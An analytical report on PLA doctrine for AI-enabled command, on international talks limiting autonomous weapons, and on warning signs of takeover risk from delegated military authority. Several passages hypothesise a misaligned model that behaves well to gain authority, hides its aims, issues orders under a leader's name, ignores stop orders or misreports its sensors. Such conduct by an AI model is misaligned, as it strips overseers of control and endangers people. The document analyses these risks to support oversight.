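Chinese writers describe modern war as passing through stages. Mechanized warfare replaced muscle with machines, informatized warfare linked the machines through networks, and intelligentized warfare will add AI to everything from weapons to logistics. In October 2017, Xi Jinping called on the PLA to speed up this change. *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (Pollpeter and Kerrigan, 2021), a study for the US research organisation CNA, examined 52 Chinese articles from the next three years. Most never defined intelligentized warfare. According to one that did, AI would "enhance, extend, and replace human intelligence".

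Much of the argument is about speed. Some PLA thinkers expect a battlefield "singularity", a point at which human minds can no longer keep up with the fighting, according to Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017). Keeping a person in the loop could then become a liability, Kania writes in Lawfare. One article in the CNA study predicts that AI will cut decision times from seconds to milliseconds or even nanoseconds.

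Most of the benefit of cutting decision time from seconds to milliseconds would come from the first part of the cut. A missile flying at 1,000 m/s covers 10 km while an officer thinks for ten seconds, but only one metre in a millisecond. The argument for faster decisions is much weaker for running a campaign, where officers usually have hours to decide.

Some Chinese writers also conclude that AI will give an advantage to whichever side strikes first. If both sides believed this, each would have less time to check a warning in a crisis.

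### The "command brain"

The PLA's long-term goal is a "command brain", an AI system that would help run a battle. Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, describes it as a distant prospect. The PLA has little recent experience of war, so it wants better simulations to train its troops and produce data for the command brain to learn from.

Takagi (2025), in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, reviewed about 370 *PLA Daily* articles on military theory from 2023. Some of them expect AI to take over command in phases:

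1. AI improves human decisions, for example by finding similar wars in history.
2. AI turns a commander's guidance into complete plans.
3. AI works through both planning and fighting, and dominates decisions on the battlefield.

Researchers in Shijiazhuang have built a "virtual commander" whose role resembles the last phase, but only inside computer wargames. The EurAsian Times' *China Unveils World’s 1st Virtual Military Commander* reports that the AI has supreme command in these games, partly because too few human commanders could take part.

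Some in the PLA prefer a distributed network to one central system. In November 2026, Zhang Guangshan and Meng Guangteng argued in the *PLA Daily* for a network in which soldiers, drones and command posts each observe and judge independently, so that it could keep working after an enemy destroyed a command post. This would spread authority more widely, though less so if every part ran the same AI model. Headquarters may also find it harder to stop a force that can keep fighting without it.

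### The division of labour

An October 2026 article by Yang Lan in the *PLA Daily* proposes that people set the direction, machines run the simulations, and people decide. Under this proposal, people must keep authority over major changes of plan, the final form of key plans and the deployment of core forces. The list is sensible, but it leaves room for software to make minor changes, which could add up to moving a fleet a long way.

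Most writers in the CNA study wanted people to keep control at the strategic level but accepted looser control in combat. In one proposed arrangement, people choose the targets, assign the mission and define success, and AI-enabled weapons then scout, strike and assess the damage on their own. If the mission lasted for weeks, this would come close to the hypothetical model in charge of a strait. NIDS (2022), from Japan's defence research institute, similarly describes uncrewed systems doing most of the fighting while people command campaigns from the rear. A minority in the CNA study expected machines to replace people completely, while another writer warned that total autonomy would be "a disaster for the whole human race".

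China's official position has consistently been that humans must stay in charge of military decisions. The Star's *China's military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025) quotes a *PLA Daily* article saying that AI must remain "a tool guided by human judgment". *PLA Daily* made much the same point on December 3, 2026. Using keyword searches, Lim found 45 articles in 2018 and 153 in 2025 that explicitly gave the final decision or responsibility to a human commander.

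Much of that increase reflects growth in the number of articles that mention AI, intelligentization or uncrewed systems, which rose from 967 to 2,513. The share asserting human authority rose from 4.7% to 6.1%. Keyword searches miss some articles, and many pieces about AI have no reason to discuss command. The figures show that the PLA has kept its public position, but they don't show that it has become much more insistent.

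### Chinese doubts about AI

PLA writers worry about many of the same problems as their American counterparts. Intercepted signals don't come with labels that a model could learn from, and enemies mix in false data. Writers in Takagi's sample also warn that uncrewed weapons could escape control, or that fighting could move faster than political leaders can follow. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) adds concerns about sensors, communications and weak testing.

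Some recent warnings concern commanders' trust in AI. *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026) reports that the *PLA Daily* called for action against models that alter facts to fit their users' biases. In November, another article in the newspaper argued that AI hides uncertainty in every link of the chain rather than removing it from command.

*Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (2025), by Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng of China's National Defense University, comes closest to the subject of takeover. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI on a par with humans. Hu was the chief designer of the PLA's first large computer wargaming system. Rong and Hu ask whether an armed force could let AGI decide when to fire. Doing so would let machines decide who lives and dies, but refusing would make the force's weapons a much weaker deterrent.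 They also ask whether people could control something more intelligent than themselves, and conclude that AI must stay under human control. The article's English translator found no visible follow-up in later PLA writing, so the article is weak evidence of a wider debate.

These doubts may not hold the PLA back for long. Takagi found that PLA authors knew about AI's limits and still expected it to create new forms of war in which many of today's problems would no longer matter.

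### Party control and the purges

The Chinese Communist Party has a saying that "the Party commands the gun", and it has been removing many of the military's leaders. On January 24, 2026, China announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, who ran its Joint Staff Department. That left only two of the commission's seven seats filled, one by Xi Jinping and the other by Zhang Shengmin, a career discipline inspector who has never commanded troops in the field.

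A leader who distrusts his officers may want to replace them with machines. Hill and Gerras argue that autonomous weapons appeal to authoritarian governments because soldiers might one day turn on the government. Nouwens suggests that continuing corruption among senior officers could lead the Party to seek AI command to avoid relying on disloyal officers.

But the same distrust could lead Xi to refuse any system that acts without his approval. He has left senior posts empty for months, apparently accepting the damage to the PLA's readiness. A leader that cautious about generals might be just as cautious about a model whose reasoning nobody can fully inspect and which, unlike a general, he can't deter with the threat of prison.

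The PLA's writing gives little support to the idea that AI should replace weak officers. Pollpeter and Kerrigan found no article that proposed it, and Lim found almost none in a much larger collection. However, a newspaper written largely for officers is unlikely to propose replacing them. Purchasing documents give the idea more support. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) concludes that the PLA sees AI decision support partly as a remedy for weaknesses in its officer corps.

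Xi could also deny autonomy to generals and drones while relying on an AI model for top-level decisions. CSBA's *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead* reports that Chinese theorists expect cooperation between people and machines to greatly improve centralised decisions. Combining a central model with so little autonomy below it may be the worst arrangement for takeover risk, because every important order would pass through one point and few experienced officers would remain to question a strange one. The model could start an attack without permission to fire if its plans were issued under Xi's name.

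The purges could also make such a model less useful. Lim argues that frightened officers exaggerate their units' readiness, and that a planning model would take in these false reports. The *PLA Daily* used the phrase "data fabrication" six times in 2025 and 24 times in the first half of 2026, though it never linked the problem to the purges and military AI. Models that work from sensor data, such as those that track submarines, would be affected much less. The AI would therefore perform worst at replacing officers' judgement, which is what a distrustful leader most wants it to do.

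### Requests, prototypes and fielded systems

Probasco and colleagues studied more than 9,000 public PLA requests for AI-related products from 2023 and 2024. One was for a system to control over 80 aircraft or other airborne assets at once, at distances of more than 200 miles. Most of the targeting requests were for finding, identifying and tracking targets, and a few were for assessing damage after a strike. ETO's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes a request for software that would use DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, to command groups of uncrewed vehicles.

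A request shows what a unit wanted, which may be very different from what it received. Many of these budgets were small, and companies often had only three to six months to deliver, which suggests the units were asking for prototypes. Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons systems, but their collection did not include classified documents, where such requests are most likely to appear.

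Official ambition has continued to grow. In July 2026 Xi called for wider military use of autonomous technology and AI, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA. The site also describes an article by Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads a PLA engineering university and wants AI to automate decisions in real time. Units seem to be changing more slowly. On November 25, 2026, Zhang Xicheng wrote in the *PLA Daily* that some units with new equipment still plan operations the old way, and warned that technology kept in laboratories and on display stands will not become fighting power.

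Exercises and parades are poor evidence of delegation to AI. A parade can show that a drone exists but not what its software is allowed to decide. Exercises could show more, but Chinese military rules issued at the end of 2025 warned against "fabricated training results", so even Xi may not know how well the exercises went. Press reports can also mislead. Pekingnology's *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu* criticises a story that used a weak journal paper to tie Baidu's chatbot to a military AI system.

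Public sources describe many Chinese experiments with AI in command, but no fielded Chinese system with standing authority to choose targets across a large force.

### How each side justifies delegation

American claims that China is removing people from command go beyond this evidence. Ross Coffman, a retired general, told Task & Purpose that China and other rivals aim to replace humans, but his example was a weapon that detects movement and fires automatically. He named no Chinese system, and American guns that shoot down rockets already fire without a human order for each shot. A US commission on AI warned, in a passage quoted in the CNA study, that China may "not be constrained by the same rigorous testing and ethical code" as the United States. Kania wrote in 2017 that the PLA "could" be more willing to take people out of the loop. Both statements are reasonable guesses about the future,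 not evidence that China has removed people from command.

Chinese writers use the United States in the same way. Kania writes that the PLA studies American programmes closely and fears falling a generation behind. Zhang Xicheng argues that an army that is even slightly slow will have little chance to catch up. Hill and Gerras quote Frank Kendall, then US Air Force secretary, as saying, "If the human is in the loop, you will lose." A Chinese planner could cite that remark as stronger evidence of American intentions than any Coffman gave of China's.

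A simple game shows why such beliefs matter. Suppose countries A and B each decide whether to keep people in charge or delegate to AI. The scores are invented, and higher is better.

| | B keeps people in charge | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps people in charge** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| **A delegates** | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Each country does best if both keep people in charge, and worst if it holds back while the other delegates to AI. If A thinks B will hold back with probability *p*, holding back gives A an average payoff of 4*p*, while delegating gives 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Holding back is better only if *p* is above two-thirds, so A keeps people in charge at 70% confidence and delegates at 60%, even though its preferences haven't changed. An exaggerated claim about B could lower A's confidence enough to make it delegate. B would then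 see A delegating and do the same, which would make the claim appear correct.

The result also depends on how well the automation works. If an AI-run force shot down its own aircraft or lost battles, and this lowered its country's score by 1 point, A would need only one-third confidence in B's restraint to hold back itself. If the score fell by more than 2 points, A should hold back whatever B did. Being slower may also matter less than the table assumes. If A could switch to AI quickly after B did, and so scored 1 instead of 0, it would need 50% confidence. But A would have to build the system in advance, and B may take this as a sign that A plans to use it.

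Even serious failures may not end the race. For example, the US military kept using Patriot after it shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. A short war might also end before either side learned that its automation was unreliable.

A misaligned model that behaved well to gain more authority might never fail in this way. Both governments would then have evidence that delegation worked, and neither would consider the harm a takeover would do when deciding whether to delegate.

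## International rules on military AI

Rival governments may be willing to keep people in charge of their weapons if each trusts the other to do the same. In the invented game between countries A and B, each had to be more than two-thirds confident that the other would show restraint. International rules could provide some of that confidence, even if no court could enforce them. Governments have discussed rules for autonomous weapons since 2014 but have agreed on nothing binding.

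### The weapons convention

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with 128 member states. Its limits on particular weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers, are in separate protocols that each country can choose to join. Members decide by consensus, so a single objection can stop a proposal. If each member independently had a 1% chance of objecting, a proposal would fail 72% of the time. Members last tightened the limits on a weapon in 1996. But the consensus rule also helps to keep the United States, Russia, China and India in the talks, because the other members can't outvote them.

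Delegates struggled to agree on what autonomy means, but nearly all of them accepted that people should keep some control over the use of force. Article 36, a British campaign group, had proposed the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, and much of the debate since then has been about how much control such a phrase should require. A standard of "meaningful" control would rule out an operator who approves targets too quickly to judge them. The United States prefers "appropriate" human judgement, the term in its own directive, and in March 2026 it again rejected fixed thresholds, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). Russia accepts human control but wants each state to decide what form it takes, its delegate said at a September meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

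### The November 2026 conference

The CCW's review conference opened in Geneva on November 16, 2026, to decide whether to start negotiating a treaty. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and kept out observers, including the European Union, so delegates continued informally. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. By the middle of the week, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* showed how isolated Russia and the United States were. In September, Human Rights Watch (2026) had counted 76 states in favour of negotiating binding rules.

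The majority then gave way step by step. Magnus Løvold, who works for a group that wants a treaty, followed the drafts through the last night. His *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that a text that appeared at about 2 a.m. on Saturday proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both phrases, and both were gone by 3:30. The states finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". A group of experts is to report back in 2028, and the decision leaves open whether the instrument will be legally binding.

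Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel resisted binding rules alongside Russia and the United States, Stanciuc reports. The Swiss foreign ministry called the result "a significant step forward" (quoted in Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). A Swiss ambassador chaired the conference, so the ministry had a reason to present it as a success. The decision commits the major military powers to work on a text, but any of them can still block that text in 2028.

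### What the draft would limit

The experts had spent three years on a draft. The version of December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), would prohibit the use of autonomous weapons whose effects commanders can't anticipate and limit as the law of war requires. It also asks states to:

- limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks that a system can carry out by itself;
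- ensure that a system can't significantly change its own mission without a human;
- ensure that people can switch it off in time, or that it can destroy or deactivate itself;
- keep it under a responsible human chain of command.

These limits were meant to protect civilians, but they also cover most of the features that make delegated authority useful in a takeover, including a model's power to extend its own authority. By the summer of 2026 the draft was firmer, allowing only a human to change a system's targets and mission, according to a statement in Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026).

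The group seems to have dropped or weakened that limit in the final report it adopted in early September. A week later, France's delegate listed limits on a system changing its own mission among the missing elements, according to the United Nations transcript. A weaker version may remain, because Turkey's delegate was still interpreting a paragraph on mission parameters shortly before the adoption. Human Rights Watch reports that Russia, the United States and others also got the group to remove references to predictability and explainability.

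Earlier drafts also dealt with actual authority. A 2024 version covered weapons that need only "nominal human input" after activation, which Article 36 (2024) welcomed. That wording would have applied to an officer who approves whatever appears on the screen, but the December 2025 text omits it.

The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes two more limits. It would ban autonomous weapons that target people and restrict the rest to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The second limit would rule out attacks on a bus carrying soldiers, which might carry civilians later the same day. The ban on targeting people could make a takeover harder, because machines that can attack only tanks and ships are less useful for controlling a population. It would help much less if a software update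 could add people to the list of targets.

### Whether the draft covers command software

The December 2025 draft describes an autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator's intervention. An earlier version had only "an integrated combination", and Article 36 (2025) warned that this could imply that all the parts had to be in one physical unit. With "functionally" added, a program in a data centre and the drones it directs can count as a single weapon system.

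The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, strengthened this reading in September. According to a United Nations transcript, he explained that the description depends on what a system can do, not on its purpose or primary function. So a developer could not avoid it by calling a targeting program "planning software", though that might work under the Pentagon's directive. The model in charge of the strait would therefore almost certainly be covered.

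Three other arrangements probably fall outside the description. A swarm sent against a specific formation that officers had picked seems to fall outside it, as it can under the US rules. So does software like Maven if an officer approves each target, however quickly. A model that gives orders to soldiers or supply depots also falls outside because it doesn't engage targets, although that authority could help it take over.

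### Broader promises

Other texts cover more kinds of military AI but require less of governments. The UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto, voted for action on autonomous weapons by 152 to 4 in 2023 and by 166 to 3 in 2024. Its resolutions don't bind governments. The United States voted for the 2023 and 2024 resolutions, then joined Russia in voting against the 2025 resolution.

A separate resolution, 80/58, led to three days of talks in June 2026 on military AI in general, including software that recommends targets or courses of action. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that the United States did not attend and that Russia opposed any binding measure. Participants agreed that more talks would be useful, but on little else.

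In 2023, the US government promoted its own rules in the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. More than 50 countries endorsed it, but China and Russia did not. It applies to decision-support software as well as weapons. Under it, states should be able to detect unintended behaviour and switch off systems that show it. This provision comes closer than any other in these texts to addressing misaligned AI. But the declaration is voluntary, and nobody would have a reason to switch off a model that hid its aims.

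Support has also fallen at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). More than 60 countries, including the United States, signed the document from the 2024 summit in Seoul, while China abstained. At the next summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 participating countries signed the agreement, according to *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI. Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine signed, but the United States and China did not. Most of the countries best able to build large autonomous forces have therefore not joined the newest agreement.

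### China's definition and the talks in Shenzhen

China supports a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but defines them very narrowly. In a 2022 paper for the CCW, it listed five characteristics:

- the weapon is lethal;
- no human intervenes or has control at any point in its task;
- nobody can stop it once it has started;
- it kills indiscriminately;
- it learns by itself and expands its abilities beyond what people expect.

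The third and fifth criteria are close to what people who worry about takeover fear most. But a weapon apparently has to meet all five to be unacceptable, and hardly any general would want a weapon that did. If the model in the strait had an off-switch, it would be acceptable under this definition, even if it could persuade its operators not to use the switch.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed military AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Lawder and Chiacu reported that, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the two leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions. No written statement from the talks recorded this, although both governments had included their 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons in their written accounts. An unwritten promise can still be useful if it leads officers from the two countries to work out the details. Until they do, neither side can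 say what would break it, because "involved" could describe a captain who switches on a swarm for a month or an officer who approves a hundred targets with one click.

### Limits that already exist

Governments limited what weapons could do by themselves long before AI. A 1907 Hague convention requires floating contact mines to become harmless within an hour after the people who laid them lose control of them. Under the 1996 protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), at least nine in ten anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery must destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in a thousand may still work after 120 days. The United States, Russia and China all joined this protocol, so the major powers have accepted a time limit on a weapon that can kill without a further human decision.

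The general law of war also limits delegation. It requires commanders to weigh the likely harm to civilians, which they can't do for drones that will choose their targets in a busy port three weeks from now. The longer the mission and the more civilians in the area, the harder it is to delegate lawfully. The law allows much more delegation in a strait that civilian ships have left.

Russia and the United States argue that existing law is enough to govern military AI. Even if it protects civilians adequately, it doesn't address the risk of takeover, because the law of war regulates how a state treats its enemies and civilians but doesn't require the state to be able to regain control of its own forces. A navy could put its whole fleet under one AI model without breaking this law, as long as each attack was lawful.

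### Mines, lasers and the value of a weapon

Governments have largely obeyed the CCW's 1995 ban on lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. But armies gave up very little, because they could still use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs and dazzle an enemy temporarily.

Armies valued landmines, and the 1996 protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) did not ban anti-personnel mines. Supporters of a ban negotiated a treaty outside the convention and signed it in Ottawa in 1997. More than 160 countries joined, and members have destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines. The United States, Russia and China never joined. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the treaty between December 2025 and February 2026 because they feared that Russia might invade them as it had invaded Ukraine.

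The landmine ban is probably a better guide than the blinding laser ban to how limits on autonomy would fare. It changed the behaviour of many countries for more than two decades, but members facing the greatest danger left. Like landmines, autonomous weapons are useful to armies that fear invasion, and Ukraine has a stronger reason to want them than it ever had to want blinding lasers.

Løvold thinks supporters of a treaty must now negotiate outside the CCW, as they did with landmines. They could then agree on strict rules without Russian or American consent. But the absence of these two countries would matter more to the risk of takeover than the number that signed. Most of the 98 supporters have no prospect of fielding a force large enough for a model to use to seize a major state.

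### Checking software

Inspectors can count mines and watch workers destroy them, but a drone that waits for human approval may look identical to one that doesn't and differ by a single setting. Suppose inspectors give a day's notice before visiting a fleet of 1,000 drones, and changing the software on each takes ten minutes. Ten technicians could make the whole fleet require approval in under 17 hours and change it back after the visit.

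Reading a frontier model's code would reveal little about its aims, and governments are unlikely to share the code anyway. In September, Turkey's delegate said for the record that nothing in the experts' report should require states to share source code or training data, according to the United Nations transcript.

Hardware offers more to inspect. Inspectors could see whether a drone has a radio receiver, which Russia's later V2Us lacked. A fleet of 1,000 armed drones with only ten operators can't have a person steering each one. Inspectors could also look for a separate off-switch or a timer that the main software can't change. Armed forces could keep sealed records of every human approval and open them after a disputed attack, though a dishonest government could forge them.

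Such checks could be useful without being conclusive. Suppose A is 60% confident that B keeps people in charge, which is too low for A to hold back in the game. Inspectors then examine B's drones and control stations. If a restrained B would pass 90% of the time and a B that had delegated would pass 50% of the time, a pass raises A's confidence to

(0.6 × 0.9) ÷ (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 73%,

which is enough. If B could reset its software before every visit and always pass, A would learn nothing and its confidence would stay at 60%. An agreement on physical safeguards is therefore more likely to build trust than a promise about software settings. It would also be worth having for a country's own sake, because an off-switch that foreign inspectors can verify is one that its own officers can test.

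## Signs that delegated authority had become a takeover risk

Inspectors can learn something about who controls a rival's drones by examining them, but most people have to judge from what armed forces publish, leak or lose on the battlefield. That material can still show changes in the five features of delegated authority that matter for a takeover: how broad its effects are, how long it lasts, how many forces are under one model, how easily it can be revoked, and how much power the model has to extend it.

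### What makes a sign useful

A useful sign is more likely to appear if the risk is real than if it isn't. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, called this "diagnosticity" in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). He gave the example of a fever, which shows that a patient is ill but not which illness it is. A large order for armed drones has the same limit, because an armed force might place one whether it planned to put a model in charge or to hire thousands of pilots.

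A useful sign must also be visible to outsiders and appear early. A fleet ignoring a recall order would be excellent evidence, but by then it might be too late to act.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a major armed force is on course to give a model takeover-relevant authority. A sign then appears that is four times likelier if this is true than if it is false. The new probability is

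(0.1 × 4) ÷ (0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1) = 31%.

A second, independent sign of the same strength would raise the estimate to 64%. Two articles about one leaked document count as one sign because they are not independent. If the drone order had a 95% chance of appearing when the risk was present and an 80% chance when it was absent, the order would raise the estimate only from 10% to 12%.

The absence of a sign is evidence against a takeover risk. If a sign had a 60% chance of appearing if the risk existed and a 15% chance if it didn't, not seeing it would lower the estimated probability of the risk from 10% to 5%.

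These numbers are invented, and nobody can measure the real ones because no AI takeover has happened. Choosing thresholds in advance still helps, because people can easily persuade themselves after an event that it confirms what they already believed.

### Nine signs and where they stand

The thresholds below are judgements, set high enough that ordinary practice in 2026 should mostly fall short of them. The signs on doctrine, exemptions and nuclear launch concern what effects the delegated authority covers. The sign on standing rules concerns how long that authority lasts, and the one on shared models concerns how many forces it spans. Review time, lost links and training affect how easily people could take authority back, and untested updates could let a model extend its own authority. The readings are for early December 2026 and, unless the table names another country, for the United States.

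| Sign | Threshold | Where it would appear | Reading | Likely false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctrine lets software start attacks | Software may attack a target no person picked, outside local defence | Service manuals, leaks | Close: the April targeting doctrine mentions AI that "initiates actions", but officials deny that AI selects and strikes targets | The "action" only moves a camera |
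| Standing engagement rules | Permission for software to attack outlasts the operation it was for | Waiver notices, accident inquiries | Not seen beyond air and missile defence | A base leaves its anti-rocket gun on for months |
| Defensive exemption spreads to offence | Weapons that attack enemies who pose no immediate threat skip senior review | Directive 3000.09, notices to Congress | Not in the 2023 text; no newer text is public | Faster purchases of counter-drone weapons |
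| Too few people to review targets | Under a minute of review per target, averaged over a month | Testimony, staffing figures | Unknown | A long list of targets that nobody attacks |
| One model across commands | The same model gives orders to armed units in two or more commands | Contracts, budget documents | Not seen: Maven is in every combatant command, but it advises | A shared map or chatbot |
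| Untested software updates | AI changes a weapon's software and no person tests the result | Software rules, test reports | Not allowed on paper for critical functions | AI writes code that people then test |
| Permission to continue without a link | A weapon may choose new targets for more than a day after losing contact | Wreckage, manuals, sales brochures | Not seen; Russia's V2U may do this for one flight | A drone finishes an attack on a target its pilot chose |
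| No training without AI | A combat unit goes a year without practising its main job with the AI off | Course lists, exercise reports | Unknown | A course drops an obsolete skill |
| AI in nuclear launch | A model can issue a launch order, or must process one before missiles fire | Laws, official pledges, nuclear command budgets | Not seen; Russia keeps the design of its older Perimeter system secret | AI tracks missiles or schedules repairs |

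Published doctrine is the easiest of these signs to check. The US Army's targeting manual, FM 3-60, makes commanders the final approval authority, according to Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle*. British policy calls for "appropriate human oversight", as The Cove reports. If either army weakened such wording, anyone comparing the old and new texts would notice. But the Senate Appropriations Committee complained that US doctrine and training had been slow to take in lessons from recent wars, so a unit may change how it fights years before its manual does.

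ARI has proposed a much lower review threshold. It wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement, with waivers for commanders and an exclusion for time-critical defences. That might make sense as a legal minimum, but it would be a poor warning threshold. At five seconds each, one person could approve 5,000 targets, Maven's daily capacity, in just under seven hours. At a minute each, the same list would take more than ten people working eight-hour shifts. Even a minute is too short to notice that a supposed barracks is now a school, unless somebody checked the site earlier, so an average below a minute would suggest that review had almost disappeared.

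The assessment of shared models could change fairly soon. Maven gives every command the same source of advice, but the services are still building their own command software. CSIS lists separate Navy, Air Force and Army projects, and treats this fragmentation as a problem to fix. The Pentagon also uses models from several companies, officially to avoid "AI vendor lock", according to an analysis from Fudan University, but a list of suppliers doesn't show which model it uses most. Vincent reports that the choice of a leader for Autonomous Warfare Command is due to reach the president by January 7, 2027. A contract for one program that could give orders to armed drones from every service would reveal much more than that choice.

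The written rule for software updates is fairly strict. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that an instruction in force since September 8 requires a person to review and approve AI-generated changes to safety- or security-critical functions. Programmes must also record which models and versions they used to generate or test software. If researchers later found that one of those models was misaligned, the Pentagon could use the records to trace the code that model had written.

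Approval is weaker than testing because a tired engineer can approve code without understanding it. Officials also have to decide which functions are critical, and they might not count a change that moves some targets up a list. Testing capacity is a better sign to watch, and it may be shrinking. This year's Pentagon budget request would cut the office that oversees operational testing by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) quotes a January memo in which Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The memo gives officials a reason to rush tests, though it doesn't waive any.

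### More autonomous weapons or more concentrated authority

The spread of autonomous weapons and the concentration of authority in one model are different trends, though commentary often treats them as the same. Suppose one army buys a million drones, each with a cheap chip that steers it for the last 20 seconds toward a target a pilot has chosen. A second army buys no autonomous weapons but lets one model plan its operations, assign its fuel and draft orders to every brigade, and its officers sign nearly everything the model writes. The second army is closer to a takeover because its model has broad authority that continues from one operation to the next, yet a count of weapons with onboard autonomy would make the first look far more dangerous.

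Spending totals have the same weakness. According to the Brennan Center, the Defense Department has put at least $75 billion into AI-driven programmes since 2016 and requested $13.4 billion for autonomous weapons for 2026 alone. A hundred thousand simple drones could make up much more of such a total than the software that directs them, though the software could matter more for takeover risk.

The signs also have to apply to the same system. In 2026, they are spread across several. Air defence guns have standing permission to fire but can't leave their posts. Maven reaches every combatant command but can't fire. Some Russian drones, such as the V2U, operate without a communications link, but a V2U probably destroys itself within the hour. The most worrying combination would be a single program with a standing mission, armed units in several commands, and permission to continue if it lost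 contact with headquarters.

Some proposed rules would cover AI authority that a count of weapons misses, because they include software that shapes decisions without firing anything. The House's draft defence act would require guidelines for AI that can "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill, published by her office (2026), lists intelligence support for lethal targeting as a "high-consequence" use, alongside nuclear command and autonomous weapons. Rules like these could make the Pentagon keep track of such software.

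### Signs that would favour the sceptics

A fair set of tests must also include signs that would lower the estimate of takeover risk. One such sign is commanders withdrawing a machine's authority after an accident, especially while the danger continues. The Patriot restrictions after 2003 are only moderate evidence because Iraq had stopped firing ballistic missiles. It would be much stronger evidence if a navy turned off automatic fire after a mistaken shot while enemy missiles were still arriving.

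Limits in law would count for more than limits in Pentagon policy, which the executive branch can revise "quietly", according to a warning in Small Wars Journal (2026). The Senate committee's draft defence act would require autonomous weapons and military AI to have:

- supervision by human operators;
- a way for people to intervene or end an operation;
- a fail-safe that allows manual control;
- records of the data and logic behind each choice of target.

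The Arms Control Association says the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. So the draft would make authority easier to revoke while encouraging the armed forces to grant more of it. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the draft would also ban lethal force without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but people still disagree about what "appropriate" means.

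LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) records that on July 14 a Senate vote to move toward debating the bill failed 50 to 46, short of the 60 votes it needed. Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026) reports that by mid-October the full House had passed its own version, but the Senate's had passed only in committee. A final act that kept the Senate's rules on human control would be real evidence for the sceptics' view, and stronger evidence than an act that merely told the Pentagon to revise its own policy.

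Shutdown drills would be even better, because they test whether people can exercise their formal authority. In a good drill, officers would switch off the orchestration software without warning the units that depend on it, and the force would operate without it for several days. Observers would measure how long people took to notice a planted fault, how long they took to regain control of the weapons, and how much of the mission they could still perform.

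Suppose a fleet flies 100 missions a day with its software on. If it can still fly 60 with the software off, a commander who suspects a fault can switch it off, though the decision is painful. If it can fly only 5, switching off may mean losing the battle. A fall from 60 to 40 to 5 over three yearly drills would be a sign that authority was becoming harder to revoke, even if the rules never changed. The Senate draft would require a means of shutting systems down, but that doesn't guarantee that anyone practises fighting without them. It does ask the Pentagon to study how AI affects soldiers' essential skills, and the results could provide some initial evidence about training.

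### What incident reports could add

Accidents usually have smaller precursors, so aviation regulators collect reports of near misses as well as crashes. In the United States, pilots can send confidential reports to a system that NASA has run since 1976, and the rules give them some protection from punishment for honest mistakes. The protection matters because the crew may be the only people who know about a near miss.

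The Senate's draft would create a similar central record for military AI, covering system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that the same bill directs the Pentagon to deploy AI agents "at scale and speed", so the record could fill quickly. Most entries would probably concern misread images, crashed drones and lost links. A few rarer kinds of incident would matter far more for takeover risk: a system continuing after an order to stop, gaining access nobody had given it, concealing a failure, or reporting something different from what its sensors recorded.

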